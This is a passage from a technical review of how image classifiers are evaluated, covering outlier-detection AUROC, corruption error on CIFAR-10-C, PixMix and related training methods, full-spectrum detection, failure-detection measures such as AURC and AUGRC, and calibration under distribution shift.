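An AUROC below 50% is an obvious warning, but the last two scores were above 50% even with the fault. Balachandran therefore proposes a check that compares two results:

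1. Train a simple linear classifier, with labels, to separate the supposed outliers from the in-distribution images.
2. Measure how well ordinary detectors separate them without labels.

If the first AUROC is at least 95% and the best of the others is below 65%, the outliers may include a class the network was trained on. Such a class is easy to separate with labels because the network has learned to distinguish it from the rest, but a detector will still score its images as normal.

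In trials with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks, the check caught 18 of 20 deliberate errors and wrongly flagged one of 32 correct set-ups. It was then run on 24 standard pairs of image datasets and flagged one, which uses CIFAR-10 images as outliers for a CIFAR-100 classifier. That pair contains no such error, but its two datasets are hard to tell apart. The fault in the document test is therefore no reason to distrust the usual CIFAR-10 results.

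The check does not detect every fault. For example, it passed STL-10, which shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10. Most STL-10 images are therefore not outliers for a CIFAR-10 classifier, yet the best detectors separated them from CIFAR-10 images with AUROCs of 77% and 80%, probably by detecting covariate shift.

### Outliers that a pretrained network has seen

For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, an image of an apple is both outside its classes and unlike anything in its training data. If the network was first pretrained on ImageNet, its training included labeled images from all 200 Tiny ImageNet classes. Images from these classes are still outliers in that no CIFAR-10 label fits them, but they are no longer unlike its training data.

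Urrea-Castaño and colleagues tested such a network, a vision transformer, on CIFAR-10. They measured the share of outliers detected when 5% of in-distribution images are wrongly flagged. The Mahalanobis score detected 77% of the CIFAR-100 images and 77% of the Tiny ImageNet images, and it did best on all five outlier sets. With the ResNet-18 in OpenOOD, however, it does worse than the MSP and the energy score. The nearest-neighbour score detected 73% of the CIFAR-100 images but 65% of the Tiny ImageNet images.

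Seven of the eight scores in that test did worse on Tiny ImageNet than on CIFAR-100, although networks trained from scratch usually do slightly better on Tiny ImageNet. This may be because the pretrained network had already seen the Tiny ImageNet classes. Tiny ImageNet also contains images of known classes, which could make the results worse too.

Familiarity does not necessarily make detection harder. In Pearce and colleagues' experiments, even plain MSP averaged an AUROC of 99.0% with a network pretrained on ImageNet, compared with 87.7% with ResNet-18 networks trained from scratch. The two averages come from different datasets, though, which may explain part of the gap.

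Zhang and colleagues compared three networks of the same design on ImageNet. After they added a simple final layer, DINOv2, which was trained on a large collection of unlabeled images, did better than the network trained only on ImageNet for both near and far outliers. CLIP was clearly better on far outliers but had mixed results on near ones. Because most existing scores did not work with CLIP, the researchers expect that scores designed for it could do better.

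For such networks, a high AUROC means that the detector can separate images that fit the given list of classes from images that don't. It does not measure how the network responds to kinds of images absent from its training data. As with corruptions, that requires test images unlike those in the pretraining collection.

### Changing the outlier classes

Even within one dataset, the result depends on which classes serve as outliers. Urrea-Castaño and colleagues propose a form of cross-validation that divides the classes repeatedly, so that each group serves once as the test outliers.

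If the known class is "canines" and the training images include no Shih Tzus, the detector may flag a Shih Tzu as an outlier even though it is a canine. The proposal therefore spreads the breeds of each known class over all parts. It also takes outlier classes from every broad group of animals, because the test is too easy if all the outliers are birds.

To check the method, Urrea-Castaño and colleagues repeated ordinary random divisions 100 times and noted which detectors differed significantly in AUROC. They then ran the cross-validation ten times. Those differences reappeared in an average of 9.2 of the ten runs. Where the 100 repetitions had found no significant difference, the cross-validation showed a difference in an average of 0.9 of the ten runs. The cross-validation therefore gives nearly the same conclusions with much less computing.

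Their experiments also show the limits of separating the classes. The next table gives the share of outliers that the energy score detected at a false alarm rate of 5%, before and after training with sample outliers. The sample outliers came from the same dataset as the test outliers, but from different classes.

| Known classes | Outliers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet | 33% | 97% |
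| CIFAR-100 | Textures | 57% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | Handwritten letters | 18% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 15% | 27% |
| Part of CIFAR-100 | Other CIFAR-100 classes | 34% | 36% |

Training with sample outliers made detection almost perfect when the outliers came from a dataset with its own style, but hardly helped when known classes and outliers both came from CIFAR-100. The network most likely learned to recognise the other dataset rather than unknown classes in general. Cross-validation over classes makes a result more dependable for the dataset tested, but estimating how a detector will handle outliers from other datasets also requires holding out whole datasets.

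## What corruption error and AUROC show together

A classifier that is more accurate on corrupted images may be no better at detecting outliers, or even worse. Some training methods halve the error on CIFAR-10-C but lower the AUROC, while others raise the AUROC and barely change the corruption error.

### Eight ways to train one network

In *PixMix*, Hendrycks and colleagues trained the same Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with eight methods and measured both corruption error and AUROC. The AUROC is an average over seven outlier sets: Gaussian noise, Rademacher noise (in which each pixel takes one of two values), computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers (SVHN), and two sets of scenes, LSUN and Places69. To save memory, they ran AugMix without its consistency penalty.

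| Training | Clean error | Unnormalised mCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.4% | 26.4% | 91.9% |
| Cutout | 3.6% | 25.9% | 91.4% |
| CutMix | 4.0% | 26.5% | 92.0% |
| Mixup | 4.2% | 21.0% | 88.2% |
| AutoAugment | 3.9% | 22.2% | 93.2% |
| AugMix | 4.3% | 12.4% | 89.2% |
| Outlier exposure | 4.6% | 25.1% | 98.4% |
| PixMix | 4.2% | 9.5% | 97.0% |

The eight networks have similar test accuracy, with clean errors that differ by only one percentage point, but their corruption errors and AUROCs are very different. AugMix cuts the corruption error by more than half but raises the chance that a random outlier gets higher confidence than a random CIFAR-10 image from 8.1% to 10.8%. Outlier exposure reduces that chance to 1.6% and hardly changes the corruption error.

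AugMix lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 it improved both measures, reducing the mCE from 50.0% to 35.4% and raising the AUROC from 77.7% to 84.9%. Mixup lowered the AUROC on both datasets. Whether the two measures conflict therefore depends on the method and the dataset.

### Mixing photographs with fractals

PixMix, the only method in the table that greatly improves both measures, is a form of data augmentation. It alters each training image as follows:

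1. Half the time, it applies an ordinary operation to the image, such as rotation.
2. It picks a random number of mixing rounds, from none to four.
3. In each round, it mixes the current image with either a freshly altered copy of the original or a picture from a separate collection.

The mixing adds or multiplies the two images, with random weights a and b:

added: new image = a × current image + b × other picture

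multiplied: new image = (current image)^a × (other picture)^b

Unlike in AugMix, the weights need not add up to one. The mixed image keeps the label of the original photograph, so a dog overlaid with a fractal is still labeled a dog.

The separate collection has 14,230 fractals, downloaded from the art website DeviantArt, and 4,700 feature visualisations, which are pictures generated to make one part of a neural network respond strongly. Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for their structure, such as contours and repeated shapes, which random noise lacks even though it is also complicated.

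To find out how much the pictures matter, they varied the collection on CIFAR-100:

| What PixMix mixes in | Unnormalised mCE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (ordinary training) | 50.0% | 77.7% |
| Altered copies of the same image only | 34.1% | 86.5% |
| Altered copies and random web images | 34.5% | 86.2% |
| Fractals and visualisations only | 31.1% | 89.7% |
| Altered copies, fractals and visualisations | 30.5% | 89.3% |

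Most of the improvement in corruption error and AUROC remains when the network is trained without fractals. Unusual pictures such as fractals improve each measure by about 3 or 4 points, and random web images give no improvement.

### How far PixMix's AUROC carries over

Three of the seven outlier sets are synthetic patterns, which few cameras will ever record. Hendrycks and colleagues report results for each set separately only for a network trained on Places365, a dataset of scenes, and most of that network's gain comes from the synthetic patterns.

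| Outliers | Ordinary | Outlier exposure | PixMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 72.2% | 93.5% | 100.0% |
| Rademacher noise | 47.7% | 90.2% | 100.0% |
| Blobs | 41.9% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Textures | 66.6% | 91.4% | 80.3% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 96.6% | 100.0% | 99.5% |
| ImageNet | 63.0% | 86.5% | 71.5% |
| Other scenes (Places69) | 61.5% | 63.1% | 62.3% |
| Average | 64.2% | 89.2% | 87.6% |

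PixMix nearly matches outlier exposure in average AUROC. But without the three synthetic sets, the averages are 71.9% for ordinary training, 78.4% for PixMix and 85.3% for outlier exposure.

The choice of outliers also seems to affect PixMix's results on ImageNet. In the PixMix experiments, the method raised the AUROC from 79.7% to 85.7%. Zhang and colleagues tested it in OpenOOD v1.5, whose ImageNet outliers are all photographs, and found smaller gains. With the maximum softmax probability (MSP), PixMix raised the AUROC from 76.0% to 76.9% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 85.6% on far ones. AugMix did slightly better, with 77.5% on near outliers and 86.7% on far ones. On the 200-class version of ImageNet, PixMix lowered the AUROC on near outliers by about a point. PixMix's low corruption error is well supported, but its high AUROC on CIFAR-10 probably owes a good deal to the choice of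 outliers.

### Other studies that report both

Chun, Oh and colleagues (2020) had already found trade-offs of this kind in *An Empirical Evaluation on Robustness and Uncertainty of Regularization Methods*, which compared common training methods on CIFAR-100 with a large network, PyramidNet-200. Instead of AUROC, they report detection error, which is the detector's error rate at the best threshold for each network, averaged over seven outlier sets.

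| Training | Clean error | Error on corrupted images | Outlier detection error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.5% | 45.1% | 18.1% |
| Mixup | 15.6% | 42.8% | 39.1% |
| CutMix | 14.2% | 49.8% | 11.0% |
| Added Gaussian noise | 19.5% | 42.0% | 25.2% |
| Mixup, ShakeDrop and label smoothing | 14.8% | 40.3% | 18.5% |

Mixup and noise lowered corruption error but made outlier detection worse, while CutMix raised corruption error and improved outlier detection. The method in the last row combines Mixup with ShakeDrop, which adds random disturbances inside the network, and label smoothing, which replaces a target of 100% for the true class with a slightly lower one. This combination had the lowest corruption error and detected outliers almost as well as the ordinary network, so lowering corruption error doesn't have to make outlier detection much worse.

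The results for CutMix do not agree with those in the PixMix paper, where CutMix lowered the AUROC on CIFAR-100 from 77.7% to 74.4%. The two studies used different networks and different outliers. Chun and colleagues' seven outlier sets include the carelessly resized versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, so their results may partly reflect sensitivity to jagged edges.

Researchers still report the two measures together. *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (2026) tests its training method on all 75 combinations of corruption and severity in CIFAR-10-C and also gives the AUROC of the MSP, but with house numbers as the only outliers. *Leveraging Perturbation Robustness to Enhance Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes some of the best CIFAR-10-C networks from RobustBench, including one trained with AugMix, and measures how well they detect outliers. The paper's own detection method raises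 their AUROC for four softmax-based scores.

Detectors that alter a trained network's internal values could reduce its accuracy on corrupted images. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) tested several of them on CIFAR-10-C and found that average accuracy stayed the same. One variant's accuracy rose sharply on some corruptions, such as contrast, and fell by as much on others.

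### Why the two aims can conflict

Training on altered images teaches a network to predict the same class even when an image looks unusual. Outliers also look unusual, so the network may learn to classify them with high confidence too. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) detects outliers only if it is lower for them than for familiar images, and robustness training can reduce that difference.

Mixup may also fail because it blends the labels of the two photographs it averages. The network then learns to be less sure of known classes too, which can shrink the gap between known images and outliers. Chun and colleagues similarly argue that mixing labels already lowers confidence, and that adding label smoothing pushes it too low.

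The aims may also support each other. Zhang and colleagues suggest that varied augmentation makes a network rely less on accidental cues, such as fine patterns that happen to occur with a class, so an outlier containing those patterns no longer triggers a confident answer. PixMix fits this explanation better than the first. Hendrycks and colleagues had expected that training the network to accept strange mixtures might make outliers harder to distinguish, and were surprised to find the opposite.

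The evidence on training networks to detect outliers is just as mixed. Outlier exposure slightly lowered corruption error in the CIFAR-10 comparison above, but in Li and colleagues' experiment it made the network worse on images with covariate shift.

### A dog blurred beyond recognition

Corruption error and AUROC can reward different behavior from a classifier. Suppose a photograph of a dog is so blurred that nobody can tell what it shows. On CIFAR-10-C, any answer except "dog" counts as a mistake, but it is unclear whether an outlier detector should flag the image.

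*COOkeD* (2025) follows the common rule of treating covariate-shifted images as in-distribution, because the classifier should be able to classify them. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) holds that detectors should also flag covariate-shifted images, because the shift can make a network's predictions unreliable. Its tests use adversarial images, generated images, and photographs with several labels.

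Each rule works for some images and not for others. Flagging a mildly blurred image of a dog discards a correct classification. But when the blur is so strong that the dog can't be recognized, *COOkeD*'s reason for accepting shifted images no longer applies, and a low confidence score is the most useful output a classifier can give.

### Full-spectrum detection

Full-spectrum detection, which Yang, Zhou and Liu proposed in 2022, applies the rule that shifted images of known classes are in-distribution. Zhang and colleagues built a large version for ImageNet. The in-distribution side consists of:

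- 45,000 ordinary ImageNet images;
- 10,000 images from ImageNet-C, drawn evenly from its 75 combinations of type and severity;
- all 30,000 renditions in ImageNet-R;
- the 10,000 new photographs of ImageNetV2.

The outliers are the same as in the standard test, so any difference in AUROC comes from the added in-distribution images. Most methods lost more than 10 points on near outliers. The MSP fell from 76.0% to 60.8% on near outliers and from 85.2% to 72.3% on far outliers. MOS, which sorts the classes into groups and classifies in two steps, had the smallest drop on near outliers, from 72.9% to 66.2%.

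The drop is even larger than it looks, because nearly half of the in-distribution images are still ordinary ones. The pooled AUROC is a weighted average of the AUROCs for ordinary and shifted images:

60.8% = 0.474 × 76.0% + 0.526 × AUROC on shifted images

This gives about 47% for the shifted images alone, meaning that a shifted image of a known class got more confidence than an outlier slightly less than half the time. *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) plots energy scores for the three groups and also shows heavy overlap between shifted images and outliers. Using CLIP did not remove the overlap.

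Augmentation helped, especially when combined with SHE, a score that compares an image's features with stored features from the training images. The table gives AUROCs in the full-spectrum test.

| Training | MSP, near | SHE, near | SHE, far | Accuracy on all in-distribution images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 60.8% | 61.2% | 83.0% | 54.4% |
| AugMix | 63.1% | 69.7% | 83.1% | 57.5% |
| DeepAugment | 63.5% | 68.3% | 78.9% | 57.8% |
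| PixMix | 62.5% | 65.0% | 77.0% | 57.3% |

AugMix with SHE had the highest AUROC on near outliers of the combinations tested. On far outliers, the same augmentations gave little or no improvement, and Zhang and colleagues leave the reason open. Different methods did best in other comparisons. In the full-spectrum tests of *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, ASH did best among the methods that alter a network's internal values. DINOv2 beat an ordinary ImageNet network in these tests, as it had in the standard test.

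Only about a tenth of the in-distribution images come from ImageNet-C, and almost a third are renditions such as art and toys, so full-spectrum AUROC depends more on renditions than on corruptions. *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that the test also changes the appearance of the known classes without making matching changes to the outliers, which makes it hard to separate the effects of content and appearance. Its own benchmark, ImageNet-FS-X, applies matching kinds of shift to both.

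The last column of the table points to a more basic problem with full-spectrum AUROC, which rewards high confidence on every shifted image, even those the network mislabels. The ordinary network's accuracy is 76.2% on ordinary images and 54.4% on the whole mixture, so it labels only about 35% of the shifted images correctly.

### Asking only whether the answer is wrong

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) argues for testing whether a score detects the classifier's wrong answers rather than whether it detects outliers. Most papers on outlier detection say they aim to prevent silent mistakes, but they test whether a score can pick out images from another dataset. That test rewards a score for accepting a CIFAR-10 image even when the classifier mislabels it. The outlier label is also partly a matter of opinion, because people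 disagree about how much blur makes a photo of a dog an outlier.

A failure label is 1 if the predicted class is wrong and 0 if it is right, so the test designer doesn't need to decide how much blur makes an image an outlier. An apple always gets a 1 from a CIFAR-10 classifier because CIFAR-10 has no apple class. A blurred dog gets a 1 only if the classifier mislabels it.

Researchers often use another AUROC to measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a random correct answer gets more confidence than a random mistake. This AUROC works for comparing two confidence scores on one fixed classifier, but it can mislead when comparing classifiers, because each classifier makes different mistakes and so its AUROC is computed on different sets of right and wrong answers.

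Suppose classifier A gets 4 of 100 images wrong, and its error-detection AUROC is 70%. Classifier B gets the same 4 wrong, with the same 70% for those, and also mislabels 12 easy images, on which its confidence is lower than on any correct answer. Its AUROC is:

(4 × 70% + 12 × 100%) ÷ 16 = 92.5%

B looks far better at detecting its mistakes only because it makes 12 that are easy to detect. If a person checks the 12 least confident answers of each classifier, B still has 4 undetected mistakes, and A has at most 4.

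### Counting mistakes among the accepted answers

The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), a measure from selective classification, includes both effects. In selective classification, the classifier answers only when its confidence is high enough. Its coverage is the share of images it answers, and its risk is the error rate among those answers. AURC is the average risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better.

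Suppose a classifier's answers for five images, ranked from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Keeping the top one, two, three, four and five answers gives risks of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5. The AURC is the average of these risks, 19.7%.

Jaeger and colleagues propose the AURC as the main measure for all work on detecting failures. They use it to compare methods that different research communities had never tested against each other. The next table gives some of their results for a conventional network trained on CIFAR-10. They left mistakes on CIFAR-10 images out of the last column to keep the focus on the outliers.

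| Confidence score | Clean images | Corrupted images | With CIFAR-100 outliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.56% | 9.3% | 22.6% |
| Maximum logit | 0.64% | 9.4% | 22.1% |
| ConfidNet | 0.53% | 8.9% | 22.4% |
| MSP with dropout averaging | 0.52% | 8.1% | 22.6% |

ConfidNet adds a second part to the network, which learns to predict the probability of the true class. Dropout averaging runs the network 50 times with random parts switched off and averages the outputs. ConfidNet's inventors reported a higher error-detection AUROC than dropout averaging, and Jaeger and colleagues reproduced this. But dropout averaging also made the network more accurate, and it had a better AURC than ConfidNet. Its lead is tiny on clean CIFAR-10 images but clearer on CIFAR-100 (6.7% against 7.3%) and on corrupted images.

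None of the published methods tested beat plain softmax scores across the whole range of shifts. Scores designed for outliers did best mainly when the outliers were far from the training images. For example, with a pretrained vision transformer and Tiny ImageNet outliers, the Mahalanobis score had an area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC, where lower is better) of 18.5%, compared with 20.8% for the maximum softmax probability (MSP). On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the Mahalanobis score had a higher AURC than the MSP, at 1.6% compared with 0.98%. A detector chosen for its outlier AUROC would have let through more mistakes on blurred and noisy images.

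Ties from rounding make the maximum softmax probability (MSP) worse at detecting errors. With the usual 32-bit numbers, the vision transformer's top probability was rounded to exactly 1 on 82% of CIFAR-10 images. Switching to 64-bit numbers raised the error-detection AUROC from 85.9% to 94.9%. Dividing the logits by a temperature before the softmax also reduces the problem.

The AURC has weaknesses of its own. Because the early risks come from very few images, a single confident mistake weighs heavily. In the example with five images, a mistake in first place adds 45.7 points to the AURC, and one in third place adds 15.7. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) concludes that the AURC does not meet the requirements for a good summary measure and proposes the AUGRC instead. The AUGRC divides the accepted mistakes by the number of all images, not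 just the accepted ones, so the same two mistakes add 20 and 12 points. With e as the error rate and A as the error-detection AUROC:

AUGRC = e × [(1 − e) × (1 − A) + e ÷ 2]

For the two classifiers with 100 images, this gives 1.2% for A and 2.3% for B, which is the sensible order.

Both areas also depend on the mix of test images. Every outlier counts as a mistake, so the result rises as outliers are added, whereas the outlier AUROC doesn't depend on how common they are. A single failure measure is therefore most useful to someone who can roughly estimate the share of images that will be corrupted or unknown.

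Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, used the AUGRC to test whether the confidence scores of more robust networks are also better at identifying errors. They compared seven kinds of adversarial training on a Wide ResNet. With Cutout as the augmentation, TRADES-AWP was more accurate on CIFAR-10-C than standard adversarial training, 76.7% against 75.3%. But its AUGRC was worse, 6.65% against 6.05%, a gap much larger than the variation across three training runs. By the formula above, the error-detection AUROCs would be roughly 78% for TRADES-AWP and 84% for standard adversarial training, so TRADES-AWP made fewer errors but its confidence scores were worse at identifying them.

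The paper's own method, EV-AT, did better on both measures, with an accuracy of 78.8% and an AUGRC of 5.3%. It trains the network to output an amount of evidence for each class and to keep those amounts stable on distorted images. All these networks were trained against large adversarial distortions, so their corruption errors of 20% to 26% are still about twice those of networks trained with AugMix alone.

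### Calibration under corruption

A classifier's confidence can match its accuracy without separating its mistakes from its correct answers. For example, a classifier that reported 73.6% confidence for every corrupted image and was right on 73.6% of them would be perfectly calibrated, but its mistakes would have the same confidence as its correct answers.

To measure calibration, researchers group images by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error is the average gap, and the root-mean-square (RMS) version gives more weight to large gaps:

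RMS calibration error = √(average of (accuracy − confidence)²)

If a classifier has 90% confidence and 70% accuracy on half the images, and 60% for both on the other half, its expected calibration error is 10% and its RMS calibration error is 14%.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of how accuracy and calibration change under distribution shift, and found that calibration becomes markedly worse. The PixMix experiments on CIFAR-10 show the same for ordinary training. The table gives RMS calibration errors. CIFAR-10-C-bar is a set of corruptions chosen to differ from those in CIFAR-10-C.

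| Training | Clean images | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10-C-bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.4% | 22.7% | 22.4% |
| Mixup | 12.5% | 12.1% | 10.9% |
| AugMix | 5.1% | 9.4% | 12.6% |
| Outlier exposure | 6.9% | 13.0% | 13.2% |
| PixMix | 2.6% | 3.7% | 5.3% |

Training with outlier exposure nearly halved the calibration error on corrupted images, although the classifier made almost as many mistakes on them as one trained ordinarily. Neither the mCE nor the outlier AUROC would show this improvement in calibration.

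Good calibration on one shift does not guarantee it on another. In tests by Hendrycks and colleagues, Mixup lowered calibration error from 12.0% to 7.3% on ImageNet-C but raised it from 19.7% to 44.6% on the renditions of ImageNet-R.

Corrections fitted in advance have the same difficulty. The usual correction divides the logits by a single temperature, chosen on labelled images so that confidence matches accuracy. Nam and colleagues ran a fixed network through the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C in turn and found that its calibration error varied considerably as the type changed. The first and last thousand images had about the same error, 20%, but very different patterns of over- and underconfidence, so one temperature could not have corrected both.

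Test-time adaptation can worsen calibration, because many methods make the network more certain of its predictions whether or not they are right. When Nam and colleagues adapted a network to Gaussian noise with TENT, one such method, its calibration error tripled. They propose measuring confidence by randomly altering an image's style inside the network's first layer several times and counting how often the predicted class stays the same. Combined with a correction for networks that have begun to fail altogether, this lowered calibration error by an average of 13 points compared with conventional methods.
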